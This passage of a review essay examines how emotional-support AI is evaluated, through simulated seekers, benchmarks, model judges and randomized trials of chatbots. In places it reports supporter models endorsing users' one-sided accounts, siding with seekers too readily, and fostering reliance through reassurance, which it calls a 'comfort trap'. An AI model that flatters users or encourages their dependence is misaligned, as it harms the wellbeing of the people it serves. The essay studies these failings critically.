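Word-overlap scores compare a reply's wording with that of the human reply, so a wiser reply scores as low as a worse one if both differ from it equally. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues' Joint model scored slightly below Vanilla on BLEU-2, although people tended to prefer it.

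### Simulated seekers with role cards

Comparing single messages can't show how a model's early choices affect the rest of a conversation. *ESC-Eval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to run many full test conversations. The researchers used seven existing datasets to assemble 2,801 role cards, each describing a person for a language model to play. They trained a model called ESC-Role to play these people because they wanted it to behave more like a confused person than GPT-4 did.

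ESC-Role played the person seeking support in conversations with 14 supporter models, and human annotators rated the conversations. Models specialized in emotional support did better than general assistants but not as well as people. Zhao and colleagues also trained a scoring model, ESC-RANK, on these ratings, and report that it outperformed GPT-4 as a scorer by 35 points. ESC-RANK can reproduce the annotators' standards without new human ratings, but the annotators had only read the conversations, and no one in distress took part who could report feeling better.

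Tan and colleagues score the simulated user's mood instead of the supporter's replies. They wrote 328 situations and 1,152 events that make matters worse partway through. For example, someone who regrets past choices hears comparisons with more successful peers at a family gathering. The supporter model doesn't receive the event and has to infer from the user's next message that something has happened.

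One of their measures is the average mood over the conversation's T turns, where s is the mood after each turn:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) ÷ T

The average doesn't show whether a user's mood is rising or falling. Moods of 2, 3, 4 and of 4, 3, 2 both average 3. A second measure therefore takes the probability of moving up between two moods and subtracts the probability of moving down. If users in the lower mood rise to the higher one after 60% of replies, and users in the higher mood fall back after 20%, the net advantage is 0.4. The measure gives more weight to larger improvements and to those that start from a very low mood.

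In English, the average mood ranged from 33.9 with a Mistral model to 49.0 with Kimi K2. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters (46.6) did better than Claude Opus 4 (41.4), a leading model in 2025. Perhaps model size matters little for this task, or perhaps the simulated users respond to a style that has little to do with helping people. Tan and colleagues use "long-term" to describe interactions with many turns within one conversation.

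### Seekers who resist or say little

Simulated seekers tend to be easy to help. They explain their problem clearly, answer every question and soon say they feel better. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026) presents a simulator that can be made difficult in specified ways. It takes nine features and a summary of the seeker's problem as input.

| Feature | Possible values |
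|---|---|
| Main coping strategy | Focused on the problem, focused on emotions, avoidant, or harmful behaviour |
| Style | Plain, upset or verbose |
| Resistance to the supporter | Three levels |
| Engagement | Three levels |
| Self-disclosure | Four levels |
| Reactions to the supporter | Proportions of different reactions |
| Message length | Five levels |
| Profanity | Yes or no |
| Length of the conversation | A level based on the number of turns |

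Heo and colleagues collected 11,066 conversations from large Reddit communities, keeping the terse and hostile ones, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,868 of them. They then added four "experts", small sets of extra weights that adjust the output of each layer:

output = W · x + Σ αᵢ · Δᵢ(x)

Here W is the trained model's own weights, Δᵢ is the adjustment by expert i, and αᵢ is that expert's share. The nine features determine the shares, which add up to 1 and stay the same for the whole conversation. Keeping the shares fixed is meant to stop a withdrawn seeker from drifting back into the talkative habits of a language model. After training, one expert mostly handled reclusive seekers and another open, cooperative ones.

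They checked how well the simulator kept to a profile by extracting the features again from finished conversations and comparing them with the originals. The average F1 score was 0.55, against 0.32 for GPT-5 working from a prompt and 0.52 for the Llama model without experts. Training on Reddit conversations therefore accounts for most of the gain over prompted GPT-5, and the simulator still departs from its profile fairly often. The psychological features are also hard to label consistently, and people labelling them agreed only 57% of the time.

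Seven supporter models then talked to seekers with 300 different profiles, and GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations. The models ranked noticeably differently than they had with more cooperative simulators, and their support skills scored lower. Heo and colleagues suspected that the judge might be marking supporters down just because the seeker was unpleasant, so they asked two graduate students in clinical psychology to rate 60 conversations. The table shows how much lower scores on a five-point scale were with the new simulator than with ESC-Judge, a cooperative one.

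| Skill | Students | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | −1.17 | −0.73 |
| Comforting | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| Suggestions | −1.58 | −1.07 |
| Sharing experience | −0.42 | −1.07 |
| Informativeness | −1.92 | −1.47 |

The students saw a larger fall than the judge in four of the five skills, so the fall isn't just a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But they read the same unpleasant seekers, which may have affected them too. A lower score for suggestions may reflect good judgement, since someone who rejects all advice may be better off with less of it.

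The low-scoring conversations are more convincing evidence of failure. With resistant seekers, the supporters kept apologizing. With seekers who said little, they kept asking questions and didn't try validation or reflection. A comparison of labels could easily miss the second failure, because Question is the most common label in ESConv and each question may look reasonable on its own.

### Seekers with a measured personality

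Before using simulated seekers in a test, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, checked whether the seekers showed the personality in their prompts. Every seeker has just learned that a close relative has dementia. The seven seekers share five personality profiles. Two profiles are used twice, one with a change of age and the other with a change of gender. Each profile sets ten traits to low, medium or high: three general personality traits, four coping styles, resilience, reactance and confidence in one's own ability to cope.

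Four language models read the conversations without seeing the profiles and estimated the seekers' traits. When GPT-4.1 played the seekers, the estimates correlated at 0.78 with the specified levels. When the researchers removed the profiles from the prompts, the correlation fell to 0.41. It remained well above zero because the scenario and details such as the seeker's age and gender already suggest some traits.

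The profile affects what the simulated seeker writes, but the readers placed a trait at the correct level only 63% of the time with the profile, compared with 53% without it. The readers were also language models, and one model may express shyness in a way that another model easily recognizes, so real people's traits are probably harder to identify.

The supporters were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, all models from 2025. Each talked to all seven seekers, for a total of 28 conversations. GPT-5.4 judged the conversations. It estimated the change in emotion from only the seeker's first two and last two messages, and scored crisis skills from only the supporter's messages.

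| Supporter | Change in negative emotion | Crisis skills (0 to 36) | Support for psychological needs | Talk-to-listen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −1.01 | 22.9 | 3.52 | 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.23 | 31.1 | 4.14 | 1.88 |
| Mistral Medium | −0.51 | 19.6 | 1.73 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.63 | 28.3 | 4.16 | 1.79 |

The fourth column combines support for the seeker's needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others, and subtracts anything that frustrated those needs. Mistral Medium scored far lower than the other models. It also started solving the problem too early about four times per conversation, while the others did so at most once.

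Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for crisis skills but the smallest fall in negative emotion. GPT-4.1 had the largest fall but came third on skills. With seven seekers per model, the differences in emotion could be due to chance (p = 0.135), so these results don't show that skilled support fails to help. Still, a study's recommended model would depend on which of the two measures it reported. The seeker accounted for 45% to 56% of the variation in emotional change, more than the choice of supporter did.

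All four models wrote more than the seekers did. This is harder to dispute than a judge's opinion, but the ratio depends on how much the seeker writes. GPT-4.1 played the seekers, and a real person who has just heard such a diagnosis may type only a line or two, which would raise the ratio. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a simulated seeker may sound calmer at the end only because it mirrors the supporter's language.

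### Counsellors who play difficult seekers

Counsellors know from their work what a difficult conversation is like. For *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited eight of them, each with doctoral-level training and at least three years of practice. Each played difficult seekers in conversations with three systems, without knowing which ones, and three counsellors tested each system. Of the eight Chinese-language systems in the study, seven specialize in emotional support and one, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, is a general model.

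Some of the seekers hinted at serious risk, and others barely engaged, rejected help, withheld the main problem, swung between strong emotions or saw everything in absolute terms. After each conversation, the counsellor rated the system from 1 to 5 on the ten questions from EmoHarbor. Doubao had the highest ratings overall but averaged only 2.3 for adapting its strategy, compared with 3.0 for the best system and 1.0 for the two worst. Yang and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only because there were three ratings per system.

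The interviews afterwards were more revealing. The counsellors said that systems missed indirect signs of danger and treated them as ordinary sadness or a casual goodbye. Some systems took metaphors literally. Many offered a sentence of empathy and then advice before exploring what the seeker felt or how the problem had developed. The systems also sided with the seeker too readily, which could reinforce a one-sided view of a conflict. ESConv labels could show none of these problems except perhaps the early advice.

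Yang and colleagues built a simulated seeker that shows most of these behaviours, but not the signs of serious risk. It talked to 17 systems about 50 difficult cases, and another language model judged the systems. GPT-5.4 did best. It scored 3.0 for adapting its strategy, about 40% lower than with an ordinary simulated seeker. The seven specialized systems scored between 1.0 and 1.3.

This reverses the order in *ESC-Eval*, where specialized models did better than general ones. Two years of progress in general models may explain the reversal. The specialized models may also have learned from cooperative seekers, which would leave them poorly prepared for one who doesn't cooperate.

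The scores for mood improvement need more caution because the simulator can lower the seeker's mood regardless of what the supporter writes. No system scored above 1.54 out of 5, and Yang and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models struggle to improve a difficult seeker's mood. The simulator forces a decline with a probability of 0.3 at every turn, so the chance of avoiding every forced decline over ten seeker messages is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. When Yang and colleagues applied this mood control alone to conversations with one of the specialized systems, that system's mood score fell from 3.24 to 1.10.

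The counsellors rated mood improvement much higher than the simulated test did, giving Doubao 3.67 rather than 1.14 and EmoLLM 3.33 rather than 1.00. The two methods agreed much more closely on how human Doubao sounded (3.33 and 3.46), so harsh scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The simulator probably portrays difficult people as harder to reach than the counsellors did. Differences between systems are still informative, since all of them faced the same simulated seekers, but the absolute scores are weak evidence of how real seekers would feel.

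### People and models reply to the same seeker

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and researchers at three American universities, compares models with people by having both continue the same 300 conversations from ESConv. In 20 of them, the seeker is angry, sceptical or openly resistant. For each conversation, three people from a pool of 12 each wrote a reply, as did each of 16 language models. Other people then compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them.

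When one reply came from a person and the other from a model, the raters preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. *HEART* also combines comparisons into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that one competitor beats another is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the first competitor's rating minus the second's. GPT-5 had a rating of 1,612 and the best human entry 1,510, so GPT-5 would win about 64% of comparisons between them. Second place went to Polaris 4.0, a model by Hippocratic AI itself, which is a reason to wait for an independent replication.

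The original ESConv replies came last, with a score of 1,343. A model that reproduced them word for word would have perfect strategy accuracy and word overlap but still rank last in this table. People can write better support than this, since the best human entry would beat the original replies about 72% of the time. Training a model to match ESConv therefore sets a low target, at least by readers' standards.

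*HEART* also tested model judges, which agreed with human raters in 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other (79.5%). A model judge can therefore stand in for a reader fairly well, though agreement fell to 61.3% where the human raters were divided. When the judges and human raters disagreed, the judges were more likely to favour warm replies that had little to do with the particular conversation.

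### Do models use fewer strategies than people?

*HEART* sorts support into 15 strategy categories, including clarifying questions, reflective listening, naming emotions and reframing. It reports that people used a more balanced range of strategies, while models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. It bases this on how often each group used its most used strategy compared with its least used one.

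| Group | Gap between the most and least used strategy |
|---|---|
| People | 60.3 percentage points |
| Llama models | 70.7 |
| Gemini models | 75.6 |
| GPT models | 80.1 |
| Claude models | 80.3 |

All four model families have a larger gap than the human group. But a model with a large gap can still use many strategies, because one reply can contain several. Suppose a model reassures the seeker in 90% of its replies, uses each of thirteen other strategies in 50%, and uses the last in 10%. Its gap is 80 points. A person who asks questions in 65% of replies and uses each of the other strategies in 5% has a gap of only 60 points, although the model's replies are far more varied.

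The human figure also pools 12 writers. If one always asks questions and another always reframes, the group looks balanced even though neither person varies. A fairer comparison would assess each writer separately and account for reply length. *HEART*'s claim remains plausible because Gong and colleagues, using a different method, found narrower strategy use in synthetic supporters.

Variety isn't valuable in itself, and the raters often preferred the models despite their habits. Variety may matter more when reassurance fails. In the 20 conversations with a hostile seeker, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to keep reassuring and solving problems. The strongest models had outperformed the average person elsewhere but only matched the average person in these conversations. The sample is small, but Heo and colleagues saw supporters get stuck in much the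 same way.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

If readers prefer a reply, they may be responding to its tone and overlooking what it encourages. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, divide support into three kinds of behaviour:

- Soothing validates the person's feelings, calms them or affirms their worth.
- Reframing offers another interpretation, explains the reaction or gently disagrees with a moral judgement.
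- Endorsing agrees with the person's account of what caused the problem or who is to blame, or intensifies the emotion.

In the case of the drinking friend, "it must be painful to watch him like this" would soothe the user, and "you're right to cut him off" would endorse the user's decision. The label Affirmation and Reassurance could cover both. Reframing includes kinds of help that ESConv left out along with Hill's insight skills, so strategy accuracy can't give credit for them.

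Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people wanting advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Each of the three reframing behaviours appeared in at least 68% of the replies. The table shows how the two roles changed the replies, in standard deviations.

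| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The gap in endorsing was wider for people who were venting. The friend's endorsements were mostly calm agreement with the writer's version of events, which makes them easy to overlook.

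Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to read one post each and its three replies, to find out what ordinary readers notice. Two annotators with clinical training had independently coded 60 of the 90 replies. Both annotators had found the same endorsing behaviour in 30 instances, and most of the lay readers shown each instance noticed it in 18 of the 30 (60%). The readers rated the replies about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 without a role, on a scale from 0 to 4.

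The helpfulness result is fairly solid. The friend and therapist roles differed by at most about a quarter of a point, which is small given how differently their replies treat the writer's story. Anyone who compared the roles only by helpfulness would conclude that it doesn't matter which one a developer chooses.

There is less evidence that lay readers are especially likely to miss endorsing. They caught 60% of it, only slightly less than the 67% they caught of reframing, and with 30 instances the true rate for endorsing could be from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsing. Their agreement with each other was only 0.40 (weighted kappa), about the same as the agreement between their average and the lay readers' average (0.41). On soothing, the lay readers made the opposite error and often saw comfort where both annotators had found none.

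Endorsing a user's interpretation isn't always a mistake, either. If a manager really did humiliate a user in front of her team, telling her she didn't deserve it is both accurate and kind. Chi and colleagues accept this and ask whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled. They didn't measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse or act differently.

### Why seekers' own ratings still matter

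The readers in *What Users Cannot See* judged replies to strangers' posts rather than to their own posts, as did the raters in *HEART* and the annotators in *ESC-Eval*. They had to guess whether a reply showed an understanding of the situation, which the person who wrote the post would know. In the EmoHarbor study, even ratings from the model judge given the most information accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in users' ratings of a supporter's choice of strategy.

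A more basic reason to ask the seeker is that emotional support aims to reduce her distress, and nobody else has direct access to it. An expert who prefers reframing may be right about most people but wrong about someone who has already heard several interpretations from her family and wants sympathy. If developers override her rating because their rubric favours reframing, they replace her purpose with their own. She may also stop using a system she dislikes, and would then get no benefit from its better technique.

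These arguments support treating the seeker as the best judge of whether she felt understood and got what she wanted from the chat, but not of everything else in it. She can't easily notice that a supporter has accepted a one-sided story when the story is her own, and she doesn't know what the supporter failed to ask. She also can't tell from the conversation alone whether a cited fact is wrong or a claimed experience is invented.

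Chi and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of evaluation. Users report how helpful the exchange felt, people with clinical knowledge define the behaviours to look for, and language models check for them in large numbers of conversations. For the message about the drinking friend, a model judge could flag the endorsement, a counsellor could point out what the supporter should have asked first, and the seeker could say whether the message was a relief to hear. Whether the advice was good would depend on how the seeker and the friend were doing some weeks later.

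## Has anyone measured whether users are better off later?

Researchers who build emotional support systems rarely check on users weeks later. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues audited papers on arXiv, where researchers often post work before peer review. They randomly sampled 91 of 228 relevant papers dated 2019 to 2026 and classified each by its title and abstract. In 60 of them, researchers built or evaluated a system. The goal was to relieve distress in 57 of those 60, and to both relieve distress and strengthen the user's own abilities in two. The remaining paper was about the abilities of peer counsellors.

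None of the 91 followed users over time or measured what Wang and colleagues call capability, the user's own capacity to regulate emotions, cope, make decisions and stay connected to other people.

The audit found no measurements of whether users were better off later, which is good evidence that they are rare but doesn't show that nobody has made them. If five of the 228 papers had followed their users, a random sample of 91 would still miss all five about 8% of the time. Abstracts also leave things out, and many clinical trials appear in medical journals that the search didn't cover.

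Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort 300 supporter messages from ESConv by what they do for the seeker. Messages that might strengthen the seeker's capability made up 43.0% of the sample, but about half of these were generic suggestions (22.0% of all messages). Another 10.0% encouraged contact with other people, and 6.7% supported the seeker's confidence in their own abilities. Only 4.0% offered reappraisal, a new way of seeing the situation, which is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues had left out Hill's insight stage. One message (0.3%) showed boundary behaviour.

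No person checked these labels. Wang and colleagues compared four AI passes over 40 of the messages, and the average agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.63). The categories also describe what a message seems to be for. From "Could you make a timetable?", one seeker may learn to plan while another learns to ask the chatbot for a plan every week, and we can't tell which happened from the text alone.

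### Emohaa: ESConv's strategies in a randomized trial

*Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a Chinese system called Emohaa and followed some of its users for three weeks after the trial. The abstract doesn't mention the follow-up, so anyone sorting papers by abstract could easily miss it.

Emohaa has two parts. One offers exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which users practise replacing harmful automatic thoughts and write about stressful events. The other is an open-ended conversation with a dialogue model built on a Chinese translation of ESConv. The model picks a support strategy based on the conversation so far, then writes a reply to fit it, much like the systems researchers usually test on strategy accuracy.

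The researchers randomly assigned 301 adults to three groups. One group did the exercises, another did the exercises and was asked to chat with the dialogue model every day, and a control group did neither. After exclusions, including 16 people at risk of suicide whom the researchers referred for professional help, 247 completed the first questionnaires. Only 134 of them answered again when the intervention ended about two weeks later. The table gives their average scores before and after. Higher scores are worse.

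| Scale | Exercises only (38 people) | Exercises and chat (31) | Control (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 12.97 to 10.13 | 12.61 to 9.23 | 11.17 to 12.49 |
| Anxiety | 16.13 to 12.53 | 15.45 to 12.13 | 14.45 to 14.26 |
| Negative emotion | 23.45 to 17.71 | 22.35 to 19.10 | 20.92 to 21.09 |
| Insomnia | 17.32 to 15.18 | 18.74 to 16.52 | 16.00 to 16.12 |

The groups changed by significantly different amounts on all four scales, and both Emohaa groups improved. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since both groups began with worse scores than the control group. Nearly half of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found Emohaa useful.

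Only a comparison of the two Emohaa groups can show what the strategy model added. The group with the chat improved by just 0.5 points or so more on depression and 0.1 on insomnia, and by 2.5 points less on negative emotion. None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Sabour and colleagues still describe the chat as having a complementary effect, mainly on depression and insomnia. The groups were so small that the trial would more likely than not have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a useful benefit.

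Three weeks later, 27 of the 31 people in the chat group filled in the questionnaires again, but only 16 of the 38 in the exercise group did. Insomnia had returned to its original level in the exercise group and had kept falling in the chat group (p = 0.010). This is encouraging, but the difference could also arise if people who slept well after the exercises were less likely to answer.

Sabour and colleagues also conclude that the chat had a longer-lasting effect on anxiety. Their evidence is that anxiety differed between the groups when averaged over all three measurements (p = 0.030), which could happen if one group was less anxious throughout. A longer-lasting effect would appear as a difference in how anxiety changed over time, and the test for that was not significant (p = 0.451). The follow-up had no control group, because people in that group might have received other help by then.

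Emohaa tested a model with ESConv's strategies in a trial using clinical symptom scales, but the trial doesn't isolate the effect of strategy choice because people in the chat group also spent more time with the system and had somewhere to vent. Isolating it would have required another group that chatted with the same model without strategy selection. The trial also didn't test whether tailoring strategies to the individual user helps. The model chose strategies from the conversation alone, and some participants complained that it forgot what they had said a few turns earlier.

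### Two weeks with a companion

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, studied a system that does take the user into account. Their companion, PAIR, interviews each user at the start about daily life, coping habits and sources of support, and it keeps a short memory that it updates each evening. When the user describes an event, PAIR estimates how intense the emotion is and how far the user can control the situation. It then chooses among four kinds of strategy:

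- changing the situation;
- directing attention elsewhere;
- thinking about the event differently;
- changing the emotional response itself, for example by breathing slowly.

This choice depends mostly on intensity and control, with personal context as an additional constraint. PAIR delivers the strategy through ESConv's three stages of exploration, comforting and action.

Nineteen people completed the 14-day study and had 1,093 sessions in total. They rated how pleasant they felt on a nine-point scale before and after each session, and the average rating rose by about half a point. It rose by 1.3 points in sessions that began in an unpleasant mood and fell by 0.1 in those that began in a good mood. Some of this could again be regression to the mean, but how much is unknown because the study had no comparison group.

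The average gain ranged from 0.37 points for directing attention elsewhere to 0.67 for changing the situation, but the differences between strategies were not significant (p = 0.897). Quan and colleagues note that the comparison is observational. PAIR had matched the strategy to the user's state, so the result can't show whether another strategy would have worked as well. Everyone also used the same personalized system, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning on the user.

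On some evenings, PAIR also asked people whether they had tried an earlier suggestion, which gives some information about what they did after the chat. Of 44 usable answers, 24 described a good result and five a partial or mixed one. Four people had meant to do it anyway, eight hadn't tried it, and three couldn't remember the suggestion. Asking this takes very little effort, and ESConv has no equivalent. But a screen break that relieves a headache is a modest outcome, and Quan and colleagues call for longer follow-up to see whether the momentary effects carried over into everyday wellbeing.

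### A month of relationship-seeking AI

A much larger trial found that a better mood after each chat didn't lead to better mental health after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that differed in their level of relationship-seeking behavior. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

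To create the versions, the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly. At one layer of the model, they added a multiple of a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector:

new activity = original activity + λ · v

Here v is the vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, and λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A positive λ made the model warmer and more inclined to joke, simulate emotions, claim life experiences and gradually disclose more about itself, while a negative λ made it colder and more formal. The positive versions therefore used more of what ESConv calls Self-disclosure, but the other behaviours changed at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the disclosures.

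The warmer versions left people feeling slightly better right after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection showed no difference between users of the warm and cold versions in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People with the warmer versions were sadder when the week's conversations ended and more likely to want AI companionship in future.

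Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate British policy. The emotional group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would put its average member at about the 48th percentile of the policy group. It did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers hadn't randomized people between the two studies. They suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better, rather than doing direct harm.

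The other feature comes closest in these trials to isolating user conditioning. For half of the participants, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and their emotions. They clearly noticed, and rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. The summaries made no difference to their emotional or social health. With about 1,000 people in each half, an average benefit of more than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

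That result is discouraging for personalization in general, but less so for choosing a strategy for the individual user. The summaries could influence everything the model wrote, but no part of the system used them to choose between strategies, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, so many of them presumably had little distress to relieve. Half were talking about policy.

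*MEM-STRESS* (2026), another study of what a chatbot should remember, has a weaker design. It compares perceived stress over four weeks between users of a chatbot that remembers physiological data from a wearable device and users of one that remembers only conversations. The 60 participants were not randomly assigned, so any difference in stress may come from who was in each group.

### What remains when the chats stop

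Most of these measurements took place while people were still using the system. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for instance, students with a wellbeing app reported more positive emotion than a control group at week six (d = 0.33). A result like this doesn't show whether people have become better at coping or only feel better while they have the app. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials that found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials didn't follow participants beyond eight weeks.

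Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, measured the effect of a single conversation after it had ended. They randomly assigned 254 adults to a chatbot session of about 20 minutes or to questionnaires only. The chatbot asked about the breakup, looked for a belief such as "I'll never find love again", challenged it and helped the user consider other explanations. ESConv's creators judged this kind of help too risky for their supporters to give.

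After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group (d = 0.70 in favour of the chatbot). After about a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 (d = 0.26). The chatbot group had kept its gains, but the control group had closed more than half of the gap. If these figures are right, the session mostly made the improvement happen sooner.

The control group's improvement is odd, because the average breakup was 18 months old and people would hardly have recovered much more in a week. People may give lower ratings the second time they fill in a questionnaire. Participants in the chatbot group also knew they had received help, which may have influenced their answers. A third of the participants were missing at the one-week follow-up.

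The trial shows that researchers can measure distress after people have stopped using a chatbot. It doesn't isolate the effect of strategy choice, because nobody received a different kind of conversation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring conversations to the user, because every session used the participant's own distress scores and the former partner's first name.

### How relief and later wellbeing can diverge

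Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot on ten evenings because she fears that her friends are tired of her. With chatbot A, the intensity of her anxiety falls from 4 to 2 every evening and is back at 4 the next day. With chatbot B, it falls by only one point each evening, but her starting level gradually drops from 4 to 2. Relief within conversation k is

relief = intensity before k − intensity after k

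This averages 2 points with A and 1 point with B, so the usual measure favours A. But the change in her starting level,

lasting change = intensity before conversation 1 − intensity before conversation 10

is 0 with A and 2 with B. Wang and colleagues use the term "comfort trap" for the case where a system helps in the moment while the user's own capacities decline.

Research on depression describes one way this can happen, called excessive reassurance-seeking, in which a person keeps asking whether others love or value them, even after the others have said yes. Wang and colleagues warn that reassurance can prolong depressive rumination, citing Joiner and colleagues (1999) and Weinstock and Whisman (2007). A plausible explanation is that each answer eases the doubt for a while, which rewards asking, and the person never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer.

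This research is about reassurance between people. A friend who hears the same question for the twentieth time may become irritated and withdraw, which can deepen the depression. A chatbot removes that risk because it doesn't tire of the question. But a friend's impatience also limits how much reassurance the person gets, and a friend may eventually point out the pattern, while a chatbot can give the same reassuring answer every night for a year. None of the trials above measured which effect is larger.

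Strategy labels don't show the problem, because reassurance gets the same label on the first evening and the thirtieth. A model given only the current conversation has no record of having answered the question before. The most useful fact about this woman may be how often she has already asked, which personality scores don't include.

Relief can also be a poor sign of whether a conversation helped. One of Quan and colleagues' participants found the companion's replies "validating what I really wanted to hear" but later had doubts about the behaviour those replies had affirmed. Some useful conversations are unpleasant. Menzel and colleagues describe reappraisal as uncomfortable by design because it challenges what a person believes, so a supporter that does it well might score poorly on a rating taken five minutes later.

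### The case for immediate relief

Relief is worth having even if it brings no later benefit. If someone is lying awake in fear and a chat calms her down, she has a better night, and that night matters as much as any later one. A painkiller is useful even if it doesn't help a broken arm heal faster, and we don't usually expect a friend's sympathy to lower our depression score a month later.

Much distress is also short-lived. A student who panics the night before an exam will feel fine in four weeks whether or not anyone comforted her. A trial that measured her only then would find no effect, even if the support gave her all the help she wanted. Wang and colleagues accept that one-off exchanges need no long-term evaluation.

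The argument is weaker for someone who returns every day, because small harms can add up. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person will come to want the AI more while liking it less. They inferred this from trends in ratings over four weeks, so it is an early sign of dependence at most. Still, it suggests that the relief may come with some harm for a minority of users, even when the average user is no worse off.

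People who value immediate relief for its own sake have as much reason as anyone else to want a proper trial, because they also need evidence that the support provides relief. ESConv's before-and-after ratings have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the conversation caused any improvement. Readers' preferences between replies don't measure the seeker's relief.

### A trial that would answer the question

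Wang and colleagues recommend comparing different support policies on the same base model, with the same safety rules, and measuring people during periods when they don't use the system. A trial of user-conditioned strategy selection could follow this plan with a separate planner that picks the strategy and a language model that writes the reply. Participants would be people with a current problem, randomly assigned to four groups:

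| Group | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The conversation |
| Conditioned | The conversation and the participant's own profile |
| Shuffled | The conversation and another participant's profile |
| No chatbot | No planner; these participants only fill in the questionnaires |

The profile would contain the participant's answers to a personality questionnaire and questions about the support they prefer, so the trial wouldn't depend on a model's inferences. Only the planner would receive it, so any benefit would have to come from the choice of strategy, not from a change of tone or a mention of the participant's job.

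The shuffled group would show whether the profile has to be the participant's own. If the conditioned group did better than the fixed group but no better than the shuffled group, the fit between strategy and person would not explain its advantage over the fixed group.

Participants would use the chatbot for four weeks and then go without it for another four, with access to crisis help throughout. The main outcome would be depression and anxiety at the end of the break. A four-week gap is feasible, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a survey four weeks after participants had finished three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The researchers would also measure loneliness and ask how people had dealt with upsetting events. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring what share of these events a person takes to the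 AI rather than handling alone or with other people. Participants would also rate how they felt before and after each chat, so the researchers could check whether those who felt the most immediate relief were also better off two months later.

The trial would have to be large. For a comparison of two groups with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the number of people needed in each is roughly

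n = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 390 people per group. If a third of them dropped out, as in the breakup trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 590 per group, or 2,360 in all. That is slightly more than the 2,028 people in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

A finding of no difference would mean little if the fixed and conditioned planners had mostly chosen the same strategies. The researchers should therefore run both planners on every turn, use only the assigned planner's choice, and record how often the two choices differ. If they differed on only one turn in twenty, the trial would hardly have tested personalization.

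A clear success would show that this planner's way of using profiles works, but not which strategies suit which users. To learn that, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to strategies, for example by giving some more questions and others more suggestions, and compare the effects for introverts and extraverts. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between those two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.
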